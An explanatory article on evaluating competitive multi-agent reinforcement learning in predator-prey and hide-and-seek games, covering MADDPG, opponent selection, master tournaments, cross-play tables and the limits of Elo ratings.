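| One method coordinates predators better than another | The same scripted or frozen prey for every method, with a second prey as a check | The prey's code or weights |
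| A policy copes with unfamiliar opponents | Held-out opponents | How they differ from the training opponents, and the scores of a random player and a specialist |
| A method produces stronger competitors | Learning opponents in training, then opponents from separate training runs | Results for every pairing |
| A policy is hard to beat | A new opponent trained against that policy | How long the new opponent trained |

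Some papers don't specify how the prey are controlled. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, test their method with eight predators and four prey, where a capture takes at least two predators at once. They write that the prey try to evade capture by "strategic movement", but not whether the prey follow a script or a learned policy, and they refer to an earlier paper for the environment. The score is the number of turns the predators need to catch the prey. If the prey follow a script, the comparison between methods is about the predators' coordination. If the prey learned alongside each predator team, a method could score better because its prey learned less.

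A reader can usually settle what such a result means with a few questions:

- What controlled the prey during training, and what controlled it during the test?
- Did every method face the same opponent, or did each one face its own?
- Is the opponent's code or set of weights public?
- How many different opponents were there? Five training runs against one frozen prey still involve only one opponent.
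- If the paper calls its test opponents "unseen", are they new policies or new combinations of old ones?
- Does the prey's reward make it want to escape?

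## Training both sides at once, and why learning curves mislead

When both sides learn at once, each keeps changing the problem the other is solving. This effect, called non-stationarity, makes training harder and leaves learning curves, the usual plots of return against training time, with little meaning.

Suppose a predator has trapped the prey against an obstacle. The prey must break left or right at the same moment that the predator chooses a side to cover. A correct guess earns the predator 10 and a wrong one earns nothing. If the prey breaks left 80% of the time, covering the left is worth 8 on average and covering the right is worth 2, so the predator learns to cover the left. The prey then learns to break left only 20% of the time, and the two values swap. The values the predator learned are now wrong, even though the physics and the reward rule haven't changed.

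### DDPG: each agent learns alone

The simplest approach ignores the problem. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent method and treats the other players as part of the environment. DDPG, or deep deterministic policy gradient, is the method that Lowe and colleagues used in this way as their baseline. It trains two networks for each agent: a policy, which turns an observation o into an action a, and a critic Q(o, a), which estimates the discounted return that will follow. Training repeats these steps:

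1. The agent acts according to its policy μ, plus some random noise so that it tries new things.
2. It stores its observation, action, reward r and next observation o′ in a replay buffer, a memory of past steps.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and moves Q(o, a) towards the target y = r + γQ′(o′, μ′(o′)). Here Q′ and μ′ are copies of the critic and the policy that change slowly, which keeps the target from jumping about.
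4. It adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
5. It moves each copy a small part of the way towards the current network. Lowe and colleagues used 1%.

Independent learning goes wrong because of the replay buffer. In the example of the trapped prey, suppose half of the stored plays date from when the prey broke left 80% of the time and half from when it broke left 20% of the time. Averaged over these plays, both sides appear to be worth 5, but against the current prey the right is worth 8 and the left 2. An agent could discard old data, but replay is one of the main things that keep this kind of learning stable.

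### MADDPG: a critic that receives every action

MADDPG gives each agent a centralised critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where x holds the observations of all N agents. In the example, the critic now estimates four values, one for each pair of choices by the predator and prey. The value is 10 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. These values don't depend on how often the prey breaks left, so data from old plays remains valid.

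The general argument is that the next state depends on what the agents do and not on the policies that led them to do it:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N)

The critic's update target is

y = rᵢ + γQ′ᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′_N), with a′ⱼ = μ′ⱼ(o′ⱼ) for every agent j.

To compute the target y, the program takes a stored step, runs the slowly changing copy of each agent's policy on that agent's stored next observation, and feeds all the resulting actions to the copy of the critic. If a predator earned 10 in that step, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and the copy of the critic estimates the return from the next step onward at 20, then y is 10 + 0.95 × 20 = 29. If the critic had estimated 25, training moves its estimate towards 29.

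The critics play no part after training, so MADDPG predators share no more information during a test than DDPG predators do.

The argument about the next state correctly shows that the dynamics stay fixed, but the value the critic has to learn still changes, because it includes the rewards of all later steps, in which the other agents follow their changing policies. MADDPG deals with this by recomputing the other agents' next actions from somewhat outdated copies of their policies instead of reading the actions from the buffer. The copies move 1% of the way toward the current policies at each update, and there is one update for every 100 stored steps, so they trail the current policies by about 10,000 steps on average, or 400 episodes of Simple Tag.

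The policy update has a larger gap. In Lowe and colleagues' published algorithm, it takes the other agents' actions from the buffer, which holds a million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 25 steps. A run of 25,000 episodes never fills the buffer, so the policy is still learning to respond to moves its opponents made at the start. In the example of the trapped prey, the critic has the four values right, but averaging them over the stored prey actions still gives 5 for each side. An implementation can avoid this by recomputing every agent's action from its current policy, and two programs called MADDPG may differ on this point.

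Both methods also need continuous actions, because they update the policy using the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes. The maintained version of Simple Tag uses discrete actions by default, so experimenters have to switch to continuous ones or use a smooth approximation to a discrete choice, as Lowe and colleagues did for the messages in their communication games.

### What the critic costs as agents are added

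As teams grow, the total computation for training grows faster than the length of the critic's input, because every agent has its own critic and every critic update needs the next action of every agent. The table assumes one prey and a first layer of 128 units, the size Lowe and colleagues used for the predator-prey game.

| Predators | Input to each critic | First-layer weights, all critics together | Policy evaluations to update every critic on one stored step |
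|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82 | 41,984 | 16 |
| 6 | 187 | 167,552 | 49 |
| 9 | 328 | 419,840 | 100 |

Giving each agent its own critic allows agents to have different and even opposite rewards. In Simple Tag all the predators receive the same reward, so they could share one critic, and only the prey would need its own.

MADDPG also assumes that the training program can run every agent's policy. Lowe and colleagues remove this assumption by having each agent learn a model of every other agent's policy from the actions it has observed, then use those models to compute the target. In their game where a speaker directs a listener to a landmark, agents with learned models succeeded as often as agents with the true policies, even though one of the models was quite inaccurate. With N agents, this method takes N(N − 1) extra networks, or 12 for standard Simple Tag and 90 for nine predators and one prey.

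### Training against more than one opponent

A centralised critic makes learning steadier, but the resulting policy may still work well only against the opponent it trained against. Three remedies change the opponents used in training.

**Policy ensembles.** An ensemble draws a policy at random for each episode, so a prey can't rely on the habits of a single predator team. Lowe and colleagues used two policies per agent in the chase and three in keep-away, each with its own replay buffer. To speed up learning, they made all the agents on one side share the same policy in an episode. With two policies on each side, there are four pairings, and each policy learns from only half of the episodes. The ensemble adds variety only within one run, since all its policies learn against the same few opponents.

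**Minimax training.** M3DDPG, a variant of MADDPG, carries Littman's worst-case idea over to neural networks. It replaces the other agents' expected next actions in the target with the ones that are worst for agent i:

y = rᵢ + γ min Q′ᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′_N), with the minimum over all a′ⱼ where j ≠ i.

Finding the true minimum at every update would take too long, so M3DDPG starts from the action each other agent would have taken and moves it one small step in the direction that lowers agent i's estimated return. If the step size is zero, the method is the same as MADDPG. A very large step makes the worst-case estimate unreliable, because the critic's slope describes the critic only near the starting actions.

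This worst case is harsher than Littman's. In Littman's version, the opponent knows the probabilities of a player's actions but not which action the player has chosen, so the value of rock-paper-scissors is zero. In the formula above, the other agents respond to the action agent i has actually chosen, so agent i would always lose at rock-paper-scissors. The formula also treats teammates as opponents. When predators must rely on each other to block an escape, the experimenter would want a much smaller step for teammates than for the prey.

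In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to compete one against one in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. When each agent trained against the latest version of its opponent, one often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions of the opponent was more stable.

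They then tested how far back in training to draw opponents from. In sumo, they trained four policies, each against opponents from a different stretch of the training history, and played the four against each other. The table gives each policy's average win rate against the other three. A draw counts as a win for neither side.

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid body | Four-legged "ant" body |
|---|---|---|
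| The latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| The most recent fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| The most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| The whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent gave the worst results for both bodies, though only barely for the ant. The best choice of opponents differed between the two. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns nothing from fighting it. An untrained prey in Simple Tag is more like the humanoid, since it mostly drifts around its starting point. An experimenter who trains predators against past prey should therefore probably leave out the earliest ones.

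Bansal and colleagues also found that policies trained for very long against one opponent did badly against others, such as opponents from a different random seed. They trained three policies in a pool, each playing against all three and their past versions, and compared the best of them with the best of three policies trained separately. The best pooled policy won clearly with the humanoid, but pooling made little difference with the ant, perhaps because separately trained ants all fought in much the same way.

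### Why the return curve stays flat

Let f(i, j) be the average score of the predators saved at stage i of training when they play the prey saved at stage j. A learning curve plots f(1, 1), f(2, 2), f(3, 3) and so on. Both sides change from each point to the next, so a rise may mean that the predators improved or that the prey got worse. The curve is flat if both improve equally or if neither improves.

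In Simple Tag, plotting the prey's return beside the predators' adds almost no information, because the two curves are mirror images except for the prey's edge penalty.

Some learning curves also move partly because the reward changes during training. Bansal and colleagues began with an extra reward for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and phased it out over the first 500 rounds of updates, or 1,000 in the penalty game. A curriculum that speeds up the prey in stages, like the one in MPE2, has a similar effect because it changes the task.

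Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call plots of this kind "effectively meaningless". That is true when the opponents are trained together, but a curve of the score against a fixed opponent does show progress, though only against that opponent.

### Playing every generation against every other

Researchers who evolved robot controllers ran into this problem in the 1990s. Their programs tested a population of controllers, copied the best with small random changes, and repeated this for many generations. In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of its own and all earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano later extended the test to the best opponents of every generation and called it a master tournament.

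The method carries over directly to reinforcement learning. The experimenter saves both sides' policies at regular intervals during training. After training, every saved predator team plays every saved prey, with learning and exploration noise switched off. This produces the full table of f(i, j), and the learning curve is only its diagonal.

In this invented table, both sides improve steadily. Each entry is the percentage of episodes in which the predators catch the prey.

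| Predators from | Prey 1 | Prey 2 | Prey 3 | Prey 4 | Prey 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | **50** | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Stage 2 | 60 | **50** | 40 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Stage 3 | 70 | 60 | **50** | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Stage 4 | 80 | 70 | 60 | **50** | 40 | 60 |
| Stage 5 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | **50** | 70 |

The learning curve stays at 50 at all five points, but the rest of the table shows that both sides improved. Each new predator team does better against the same prey (down any column), and each new prey is harder for the same predators to catch (along any row).

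The second table uses strategies that really occurred in Nolfi and Floreano's experiments. Predators can chase the prey or wait in ambush, and prey can hide by a wall or keep running. Suppose that a chaser catches a hider 80% of the time and a runner 20% of the time, while an ambusher catches a runner 80% of the time and a hider 20% of the time. Training then goes round in a circle:

- Stage 1: the predators chase half the time and ambush half the time, and the prey always hides. Chasing pays, so the predators do more of it.
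- Stage 2: the predators always chase, and the prey has begun to run half the time. Running pays.
- Stage 3: the prey always runs, and the predators have gone back to ambushing half the time. Ambush pays.
- Stage 4: the predators always ambush, and the prey has begun to hide half the time. Hiding pays.
- Stage 5: everybody is back at stage 1.

| Predators from | Prey 1 | Prey 2 | Prey 3 | Prey 4 | Prey 5 | Average |
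|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | **50** | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stage 2 | 80 | **50** | 20 | 50 | 80 | 56 |
| Stage 3 | 50 | 50 | **50** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stage 4 | 20 | 50 | 80 | **50** | 20 | 44 |
| Stage 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** | 50 |

The learning curve is the same as before, but the averages have no upward trend, and the predators of stage 4 catch the prey of stage 1 only 20% of the time. A test against recent opponents would miss this, because the predators of stages 2 to 5 catch the prey of the previous stage 80%, 50%, 80% and 50% of the time. These rates are never lower than their rates against prey of their own stage, and are often higher.

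The predators of stages 1 and 3 are also the best possible in this game, since no prey can hold them below 50%. Training reaches that mixture twice and leaves it both times, because another strategy does better against the current prey.

### What the evolved robots did

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano simulated two small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 cm wide. The predator had a camera, and the prey was twice as fast but could sense only objects within 3 or 4 cm. The researchers evolved 100 controllers for each side over 100 generations, testing each controller against the best opponents of the previous ten generations, and repeated the experiment ten times.

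The master tournament showed no improvement when averaged over the ten runs. The predators switched between chasing and waiting, and the prey between hiding and running. In the best run, the prey first took up running in generation 21, dropped it after 15 generations, and returned to it in generations 58 and 98. The predators began waiting in ambush in generation 10, dropped it after 28 generations, and returned to it in generation 57.

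Nolfi and Floreano tried two changes. In the first, which other researchers had named the "Hall of Fame", each controller met ten opponents drawn from all previous generations, not just the last ten. The master tournament then showed steady progress, and strategies changed less abruptly. In the second, they gave the prey a camera with a wide field of view and went back to recent opponents. This also produced progress, probably because the prey could now improve its way of escaping instead of having to switch to another. What the players can observe may therefore affect whether a game produces a cycle or an arms race, in which each side's gains force the other to improve. The MPE2 settings that limit observation to the nearest neighbours could matter in the same way.

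They also combined the camera with the Hall of Fame. This improved the master tournament results further, but the resulting robots did not beat those trained only against recent opponents. If anything, they tended to lose to them, though results varied a lot between runs. A master tournament compares policies with opponents from the same run, which may be weak or all alike.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, separate three kinds of progress: local, against current opponents; historical, against opponents from earlier in the same run; and global, against all possible opponents. A learning curve with co-trained opponents cannot establish any of them. The part of the table below the diagonal, where predators meet older prey, shows historical progress. The part above it, where predators meet prey that did not exist when they trained, gives some indication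 of global progress, though opponents from separate runs test that better.

One study compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simulated chase between two robots, with ten runs per method and 75 billion simulated steps per run. In three of the methods, the robots trained against an archive of past opponents. They improved over the long term but sometimes got worse along the way. The fourth method, called Generalist, keeps 80 controllers on each side. Every 20 generations it tests the newly trained controllers against all 80 opponents, including those they have not trained against, and keeps only the ones that score higher than existing ones. It was the only method whose robots improved in every phase of training.

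When Nolfi and Pagliuca played the best robots from all 40 runs against each other, Generalist predators scored 0.57 on average and those from the simplest archive scored 0.28, where 1 means an immediate catch and 0 means no catch. Nolfi had helped develop Generalist. The experiment also covers only one game, so Generalist's lead may not carry over to others. The result still supports the principle behind Generalist, that each improvement should be checked against opponents that were not used to produce it.

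### Reading a less tidy table

Real tables rarely look like the two invented ones. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published plots of the Cliff and Miller kind. Eight showed progress, four showed very little change and ten had a patchwork of blocks and stripes that they call "tartan". None had the regular diagonal bands that a perfect cycle should produce.

Some researchers had read the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this by evolving players for rock-paper-scissors, where the strategies are known exactly. With a simple encoding of the strategies, the players cycled regularly, about once every 40 generations, and the plot showed clear bands. The tartan pattern appeared when other versions cycled irregularly, but also when strategies drifted at random. The table can therefore show that progress is absent, but not why. To establish a cycle, an experimenter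 has to look at what the policies do, as Nolfi and Floreano did by recording each robot's speed and its distance from its opponent.

In Simple Tag, useful measurements include the prey's average speed, the share of time it spends outside the area, and the average distance between predators. If these return to earlier values while the table shows old opponents winning again, the policies are probably cycling.

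The tournament takes little compute for games this small. Ten saved versions of each side make 100 pairings, and playing 200 episodes per pairing takes 500,000 steps, fewer than the 625,000 in a 25,000-episode training run. These episodes also run faster than training episodes because they involve no learning.

### Hide-and-seek: an arms race in six stages

The best-known example of strategies building on each other comes from a larger game. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each hider earns 1 for every step in which all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent loses 10 for leaving the play area. The hiders have the first 40% of the episode to prepare, while the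 seekers cannot move. Agents get no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

The agents trained by self-play, with a critic that received the full state of the game. Six strategies appeared, each countering the one before.

| Stage | New strategy | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | 25 million |
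| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth stage to be the last. In the fifth, agents exploit a quirk of the simulator that lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is holding. The researchers don't expect further stages in this version of the game.

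Baker and colleagues report that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth stage. That is over 5,000 times the 25,000 episodes covered by Lowe and colleagues' learning curves. Models trained with much smaller batches never reached it, and fewer stages appeared when the layout varied less between episodes. Agents that show no arms race in a chase game after 25,000 episodes may not have trained for long enough, though Simple Tag has no movable objects and so much less to discover.

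The return curve was a poor guide to these stages. The hiders' return kept falling after they learned the sixth strategy, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. They add that rating a policy against its earlier versions can show that it has improved, but not whether it has learned a new skill or got better at an old one.

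To test what the agents had learned, they were trained further on each of five new tasks in the same simulator. Their results were compared with those of agents that started from scratch and agents that had first trained on a reward for exploring.

- In three tasks, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and ended with a higher reward than both other groups, but only slightly. These were locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites.
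- In counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall, they did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore.
- In building a shelter around an object, they ended level with the agents that started from scratch and learned a little more slowly.

The last result is the most surprising, since these agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to reuse them. Most of these comparisons use three random seeds, which is few for such small differences, so they are weak evidence about the size of any benefit. They are still good evidence that the agents had not acquired a general ability to build. The six stages of increasingly clever play are progress within the game, but they do not show that the policies will be good at anything else.

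### The same game with a pretrained agent

MirroS's *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from an AI lab, revisits hide-and-seek with an agent built on a pretrained foundation model. A single hider prepares the scene, then hands over to a single seeker. Each observes the world only through computer-generated first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs. Training doesn't change the model's weights. After each round of five games, the agent in each role reviews its attempts and adds notes to a written "playbook", which its successor reads before the next round.

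The hiders were building shelters by the fourth round (about 20 games), and the seekers were using a ramp to climb over walls by the tenth (about 50 games). The 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million episodes, respectively. MirroS contrasts "just 4 rounds" with "millions" in its abstract, but notes in the report that the comparison is not a ratio of learning efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random weights and had to discover everything, including how to move, while the pretrained agent already knew about ramps, walls and hiding and had to learn how to use them in this simulator. Its training data may even have included descriptions of the 2019 strategies, which many articles have covered. The games also differed, and the results come from one recorded run.

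In 2019, a shelter was evidence that competition had produced a new skill, because the agents had no other source for it. In this study the agent is pretrained, so a shelter could come from the competition, the playbooks or its pretraining. An experimenter can separate these sources by running the same number of rounds with a seeker that never improves, and again with the playbooks erased after each round. If the shelters appear just as early, the opponent's learning did not produce them.

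Each agent still faces a moving target, although the target now changes between rounds instead of after every update. A seeker that wins half its games in every round may be improving as fast as the hider, or the two may be cycling through the same strategies. The tournament is easy to run from saved playbooks, since each one is a complete record of what that role had learned by then. Ten rounds give 100 pairings. At five games per pairing, that is 500 games, ten times as many as the agents played while learning.

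## Playing policies against each other and reading the table

A tournament between saved versions from one training run shows whether that run made progress. To compare two training methods, an experimenter has to play policies from different methods and runs against each other. This gives a table with one score for each pairing, which the experimenter reads separately for predators and prey.

### Filling the table

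To compare two methods in a chase:

1. With each method, train predators and prey together, and repeat the training from several random seeds.
2. Freeze all the policies and switch off exploration noise.
3. Play every predator team against every prey, using the same list of starting positions for each pairing.
4. Enter the average scores in a table with predators in the rows and prey in the columns. Make one table for contact frames and another for the share of episodes with a catch.
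5. Compare predators only within a column, where they all face the same prey. Compare prey only within a row, where they all face the same predators.

Without the third step, training one pair with each method and comparing the two scores can hide an improvement. Suppose a new method's predators make four more touches per episode than the old method's against any given prey, and its prey avoids four more touches per episode against any given predators. The new pair then scores the same as the old pair, although the new method is better in both roles. If the method had improved only the prey, its pair would score lower, and a reader who took the score as a measure of the predators would conclude that the method had failed.

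### The 2017 chase results

In 2017 Lowe and colleagues reported results for all four pairings of MADDPG and DDPG, with prey either 30% or 100% faster than the three predators. The table gives the average number of touches per episode over three training runs.

| Predators | MADDPG prey, 30% faster | DDPG prey, 30% faster | MADDPG prey, 100% faster | DDPG prey, 100% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
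| MADDPG | 11.0 | 16.1 | 0.202 | 0.405 |
| DDPG | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.298 | 0.321 |

With the slightly faster prey, MADDPG predators made more touches than DDPG predators, by 0.7 against MADDPG prey and 6.7 against DDPG prey. Fewer touches are better for the prey, and their ranking depends on the predators. MADDPG prey did much better than DDPG prey against MADDPG predators (11.0 touches versus 16.1) but slightly worse against DDPG predators (10.3 versus 9.4).

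With the much faster prey, the ranking of the predators depends on the opponent. MADDPG predators did better against DDPG prey (0.405 touches per episode versus 0.321), and DDPG predators did better against MADDPG prey (0.298 versus 0.202). MADDPG prey did better against both kinds of predator. All four figures are close to zero because three predators can rarely corner a prey that fast, so the differences between predators amount to about one touch in ten episodes.

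Lowe and colleagues write that, in their competitive games, MADDPG always outperforms DDPG "when directly pitted against it". That is true if a direct contest means two rounds, with each method playing the predators once. MADDPG wins 16.1 to 10.3 in the slower game and 0.405 to 0.298 in the faster one. These results don't show that MADDPG trains the better policy for each role. It comes out ahead in six of the eight comparisons that can be made within a row or column of the table.

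The comparison between 16.1 and 10.3 changes both the predators and the prey, and the other two pairings do not show which change produced the lead. Starting from DDPG predators against MADDPG prey, switching the prey to DDPG lowers the score from 10.3 to 9.4, and then switching the predators to MADDPG raises it to 16.1, so the predators seem to account for the whole lead. In the other order, switching the predators raises the score only to 11.0 and switching the prey then adds 5.1, so the prey seem to account for nearly all of it. Three of the four pairings score between 9.4 and 11.0, and the exception is MADDPG predators against DDPG prey, so the safest reading is that DDPG prey could not cope with MADDPG predators.

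Even this reading is uncertain, because Lowe and colleagues give no measure of the spread between their three runs, and a gap as small as 0.9 touches may be chance. They also do not explain whether the mixed pairs trained together or met only for the test. If they trained together, each row contains two different predator teams, and the MADDPG team that scored 16.1, unlike the one that scored 11.0, had a whole training run to adapt to a DDPG prey.

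### The 2017 ensemble results

Lowe and colleagues tested policy ensembles in the same way, pairing single policies with ensembles in each role. In keep-away, with one attacker and one defender, they measured how many frames per episode the defender spent on the target.

| Defender | Against a single attacker policy | Against an ensemble of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 7.94 | 7.74 |
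| Ensemble | 8.35 | 8.11 |

The ensemble defender did better against both attackers, by about 0.4 frames, and the ensemble attacker did better against both defenders, by about 0.2 frames. The rankings here don't depend on the opponent, but the differences are small for a 25-frame episode.

For the chase, with four predators and one obstacle, the table gives touches per episode.

| Predators | Against a single prey policy | Against an ensemble of prey |
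|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 0.201 | 0.125 |
| Ensemble | 0.211 | 0.170 |

The "adversary" in Lowe and colleagues' version of this table is the prey, so low scores are good for it. The ensemble did better in both roles against both opponents, but one of the gaps, between 0.201 and 0.211, is only ten touches in 1,000 test episodes.

In physical deception, the ensemble seeker spent more frames at the target than the single seeker did, against both teams. The ensemble team also defended better than the single team. Against it, the ensemble seeker spent 1.11 fewer frames at the target and the single seeker 0.15 fewer. Across the three games, all twelve comparisons within a row or column favour the ensemble, a more consistent result than MADDPG's six out of eight against DDPG.

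Lowe and colleagues write that ensembles facing single policies won "by a large margin" compared with the reverse pairing. But the two pairings differ by only 0.61 frames in keep-away and 0.086 touches in the chase (about one touch in twelve episodes). The chart they refer to rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. If it set the lowest of the four scores in each game to 0 and the highest to 1, these two pairings would appear as 0 and 1 in every game, however small the gap between them.

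### Replications and later comparisons

Google (2018) published a notebook that repeats physical deception and a cooperative game from the 2017 work, but not the chase. The researcher trained each pairing of methods together, with three to five runs per pairing and 60,000 episodes per run. The table lists the results for two landmarks beside the 2017 figures.

| Team | Seeker | Team success, 2017 | Team success, replication | Seeker success, 2017 | Seeker success, replication |
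|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 94.7% | 39.2% | 34.0% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 94.8% | 16.4% | 31.9% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 44.6% | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 52.5% | 38.6% | 35.6% |

MADDPG teams again reached the target far more often than DDPG teams, and by a wider margin than in 2017. According to the notebook, part of the difference is due to DDPG, which varied more from run to run. The true gap may be wider, because one of the five runs that the code averages for the row with DDPG teams and MADDPG seekers has the file name of a run from the opposite pairing.

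The seekers' results did not replicate. In 2017 their success ranged from 16.4% to 59.0% depending on the pairing, but in the replication it stayed between 32% and 36%. The seekers in the replication appear to have been hedging. The notebook counts a seeker as successful if it ends within 0.4 of the target, a threshold the researcher picked because it gave results resembling those of 2017. A seeker that always stops halfway between the landmarks succeeds whenever the landmarks are less than 0.8 apart, which happens in about 34% of random layouts. If the seekers were hedging, their success rates don't show which method hides the target better. The replication supports the claim that MADDPG teams steer and coordinate better than DDPG teams, but not the claim that they deceive better.

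In the cooperative game, where three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding, MADDPG again kept the agents closer to the landmarks than DDPG did. In 2017 its agents also collided much less often than DDPG's (0.209 against 0.375 collisions per episode), but in Google's runs both methods' agents collided about equally often.

Later predator-prey studies compare only predators. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) trained DDPG and MADDPG with the same settings for two hunters, which must both be close to a randomly moving prey to catch it. The two methods had similar medians, but MADDPG's results varied less, which agrees with the notebook's finding about variation between runs.

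*MAGIC* (2026) uses MADDPG as a baseline in particle games, with five runs per method. In its predator-prey game, MADDPG scored 34.1 points, the lowest of the five methods listed, while the paper's own method scored 57.6. In a version with ten agents, MADDPG scored 15.3. These scores are rewards for cooperating predators, so they can't be compared directly with the touches reported in 2017. They suggest that MADDPG is now a weak baseline for coordination and that beating it no longer shows much.

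*Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning via Action Inference* (2026) trained predators and prey together with MADDPG, froze the prey, and then trained new predators against it with standard MADDPG and with two variants. The experiment tested which predators learn to coordinate fastest. But the prey had learned to evade standard MADDPG predators, so it may be harder for new standard predators to catch than for the variants, if the variants chase differently.

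### Cross-play between runs

Two runs of the same method can produce policies that play quite differently, so the procedure above also pairs policies from different runs of one method. This test, called cross-play, can pair policies as opponents or as team-mates.

Cross-play between opponents matches predators from one training run against prey from another. The predators' score may fall if they learned habits that work only against their own prey, or rise if their own prey had learned to avoid them in particular. A change in either direction shows that the policies fit the opponents they trained with. A master tournament cannot replace this test, however large it is. The one in *A Framework for Learning Predator-prey Agents from Simulation to Real World* (2020) has 10,000 pairings, but all its players descend from the same two populations.

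Policies can be tested as team-mates by pairing one predator from each of two training runs. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, ran this test in Simple Tag with two predators, one prey, two obstacles and episodes of 100 steps. They first trained the prey and froze it, then trained 30 pairs of predators with IPPO, in which each agent learns separately with a standard policy-gradient method, and 30 pairs with their own method, SRPO.

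SRPO trains each predator beside an imaginary team-mate that tries to spoil its results. If x is the predator's policy, y is the real team-mate's policy and U is the expected return, the predator maximises

min over p of [ U(x, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, y) ].

Here p is the imaginary team-mate's policy, and KL(p, y) measures how far p departs from y. The second term penalizes the imaginary team-mate for behaving in ways the real one never would. A larger τ weakens this penalty and makes the predator more cautious about its partner. In this game Qu and colleagues set τ to 10.

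They then played every combination of partners for 100 episodes each, which gave a 60 by 60 table. On the diagonal, predators hunt with the partner they trained with, and in all other cells they hunt with a partner from another run. Filling the table takes 36 million steps, slightly more than the 30 million of a single training run.

On the diagonal, IPPO predators scored slightly higher than SRPO predators. With unfamiliar partners, the IPPO predators' score dropped sharply, while the SRPO predators' score changed much less. A paper that reported only training scores would therefore have ranked IPPO first.

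Qu and colleagues trace the drop to free-riding. Simple Tag rewards both predators for any touch, so a pair can score well if one chases and the other does little. Suppose the first predator does the chasing in run 1 and the second does it in run 2, and both pairs catch their prey. Combining the first predator from run 1 with the second from run 2 gives a team with two chasers, but combining the first from run 2 with the second from run 1 gives a team with none, which scores close to zero. Over many runs, this produces a checkerboard of high and low scores, which they saw in IPPO's part of the table.

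The researchers repeated the test with a prey that none of the predators had met. IPPO's scores again fell much further than SRPO's, which suggests that the IPPO predators had also fitted to one prey's habits. This evidence comes from a single new prey, and the researchers chose a test that suits SRPO's purpose. SRPO also takes about twice as long to train. But the test itself takes little compute, and it reveals free-riding that can't be seen in a team's return.

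### Elo ratings

A table with many policies is hard to take in, so researchers often reduce it to one number per policy. The best-known way is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. If policies i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted probability that i beats j is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. After each game, the rating of i changes according to

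rᵢ ← rᵢ + K(S − p),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant such as 32. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. A policy with a 76% chance gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't, so surprising results move the ratings most.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Elo is defined only for symmetric two-player zero-sum games. It therefore does not directly fit a chase, where predators never play against other predators. An experimenter can have two policies swap roles halfway through a match, but the rating then mixes skill as predator with skill as prey. Alternatively, the experimenter can rate predators and prey separately in a pool where every game pairs one of each. Predators' ratings are then comparable with each other, but the gap between predators' and prey's ratings mostly reflects how hard the game is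 for each side.

A single number per policy cannot describe non-transitive results, in which A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. For example, in matches where the policies swap roles at half-time, A might beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 60% of the time, and C beat A 60% of the time. If all three pairs play equally often, the Elo ratings settle at about 72 for A, 0 for C and −72 for B, relative to their average.

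| Match | True probability | Probability according to Elo |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 70% |
| A beats C | 40% | 60% |
| B beats C | 60% | 40% |

Elo names the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. More games won't help, because the ratings have already settled.

The ratings also depend on who plays whom. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever results do not fit the Elo formula exactly, there are two match schedules that give different final ratings. In the example above, any of the policies can come first, depending on which of the three match-ups is dropped.

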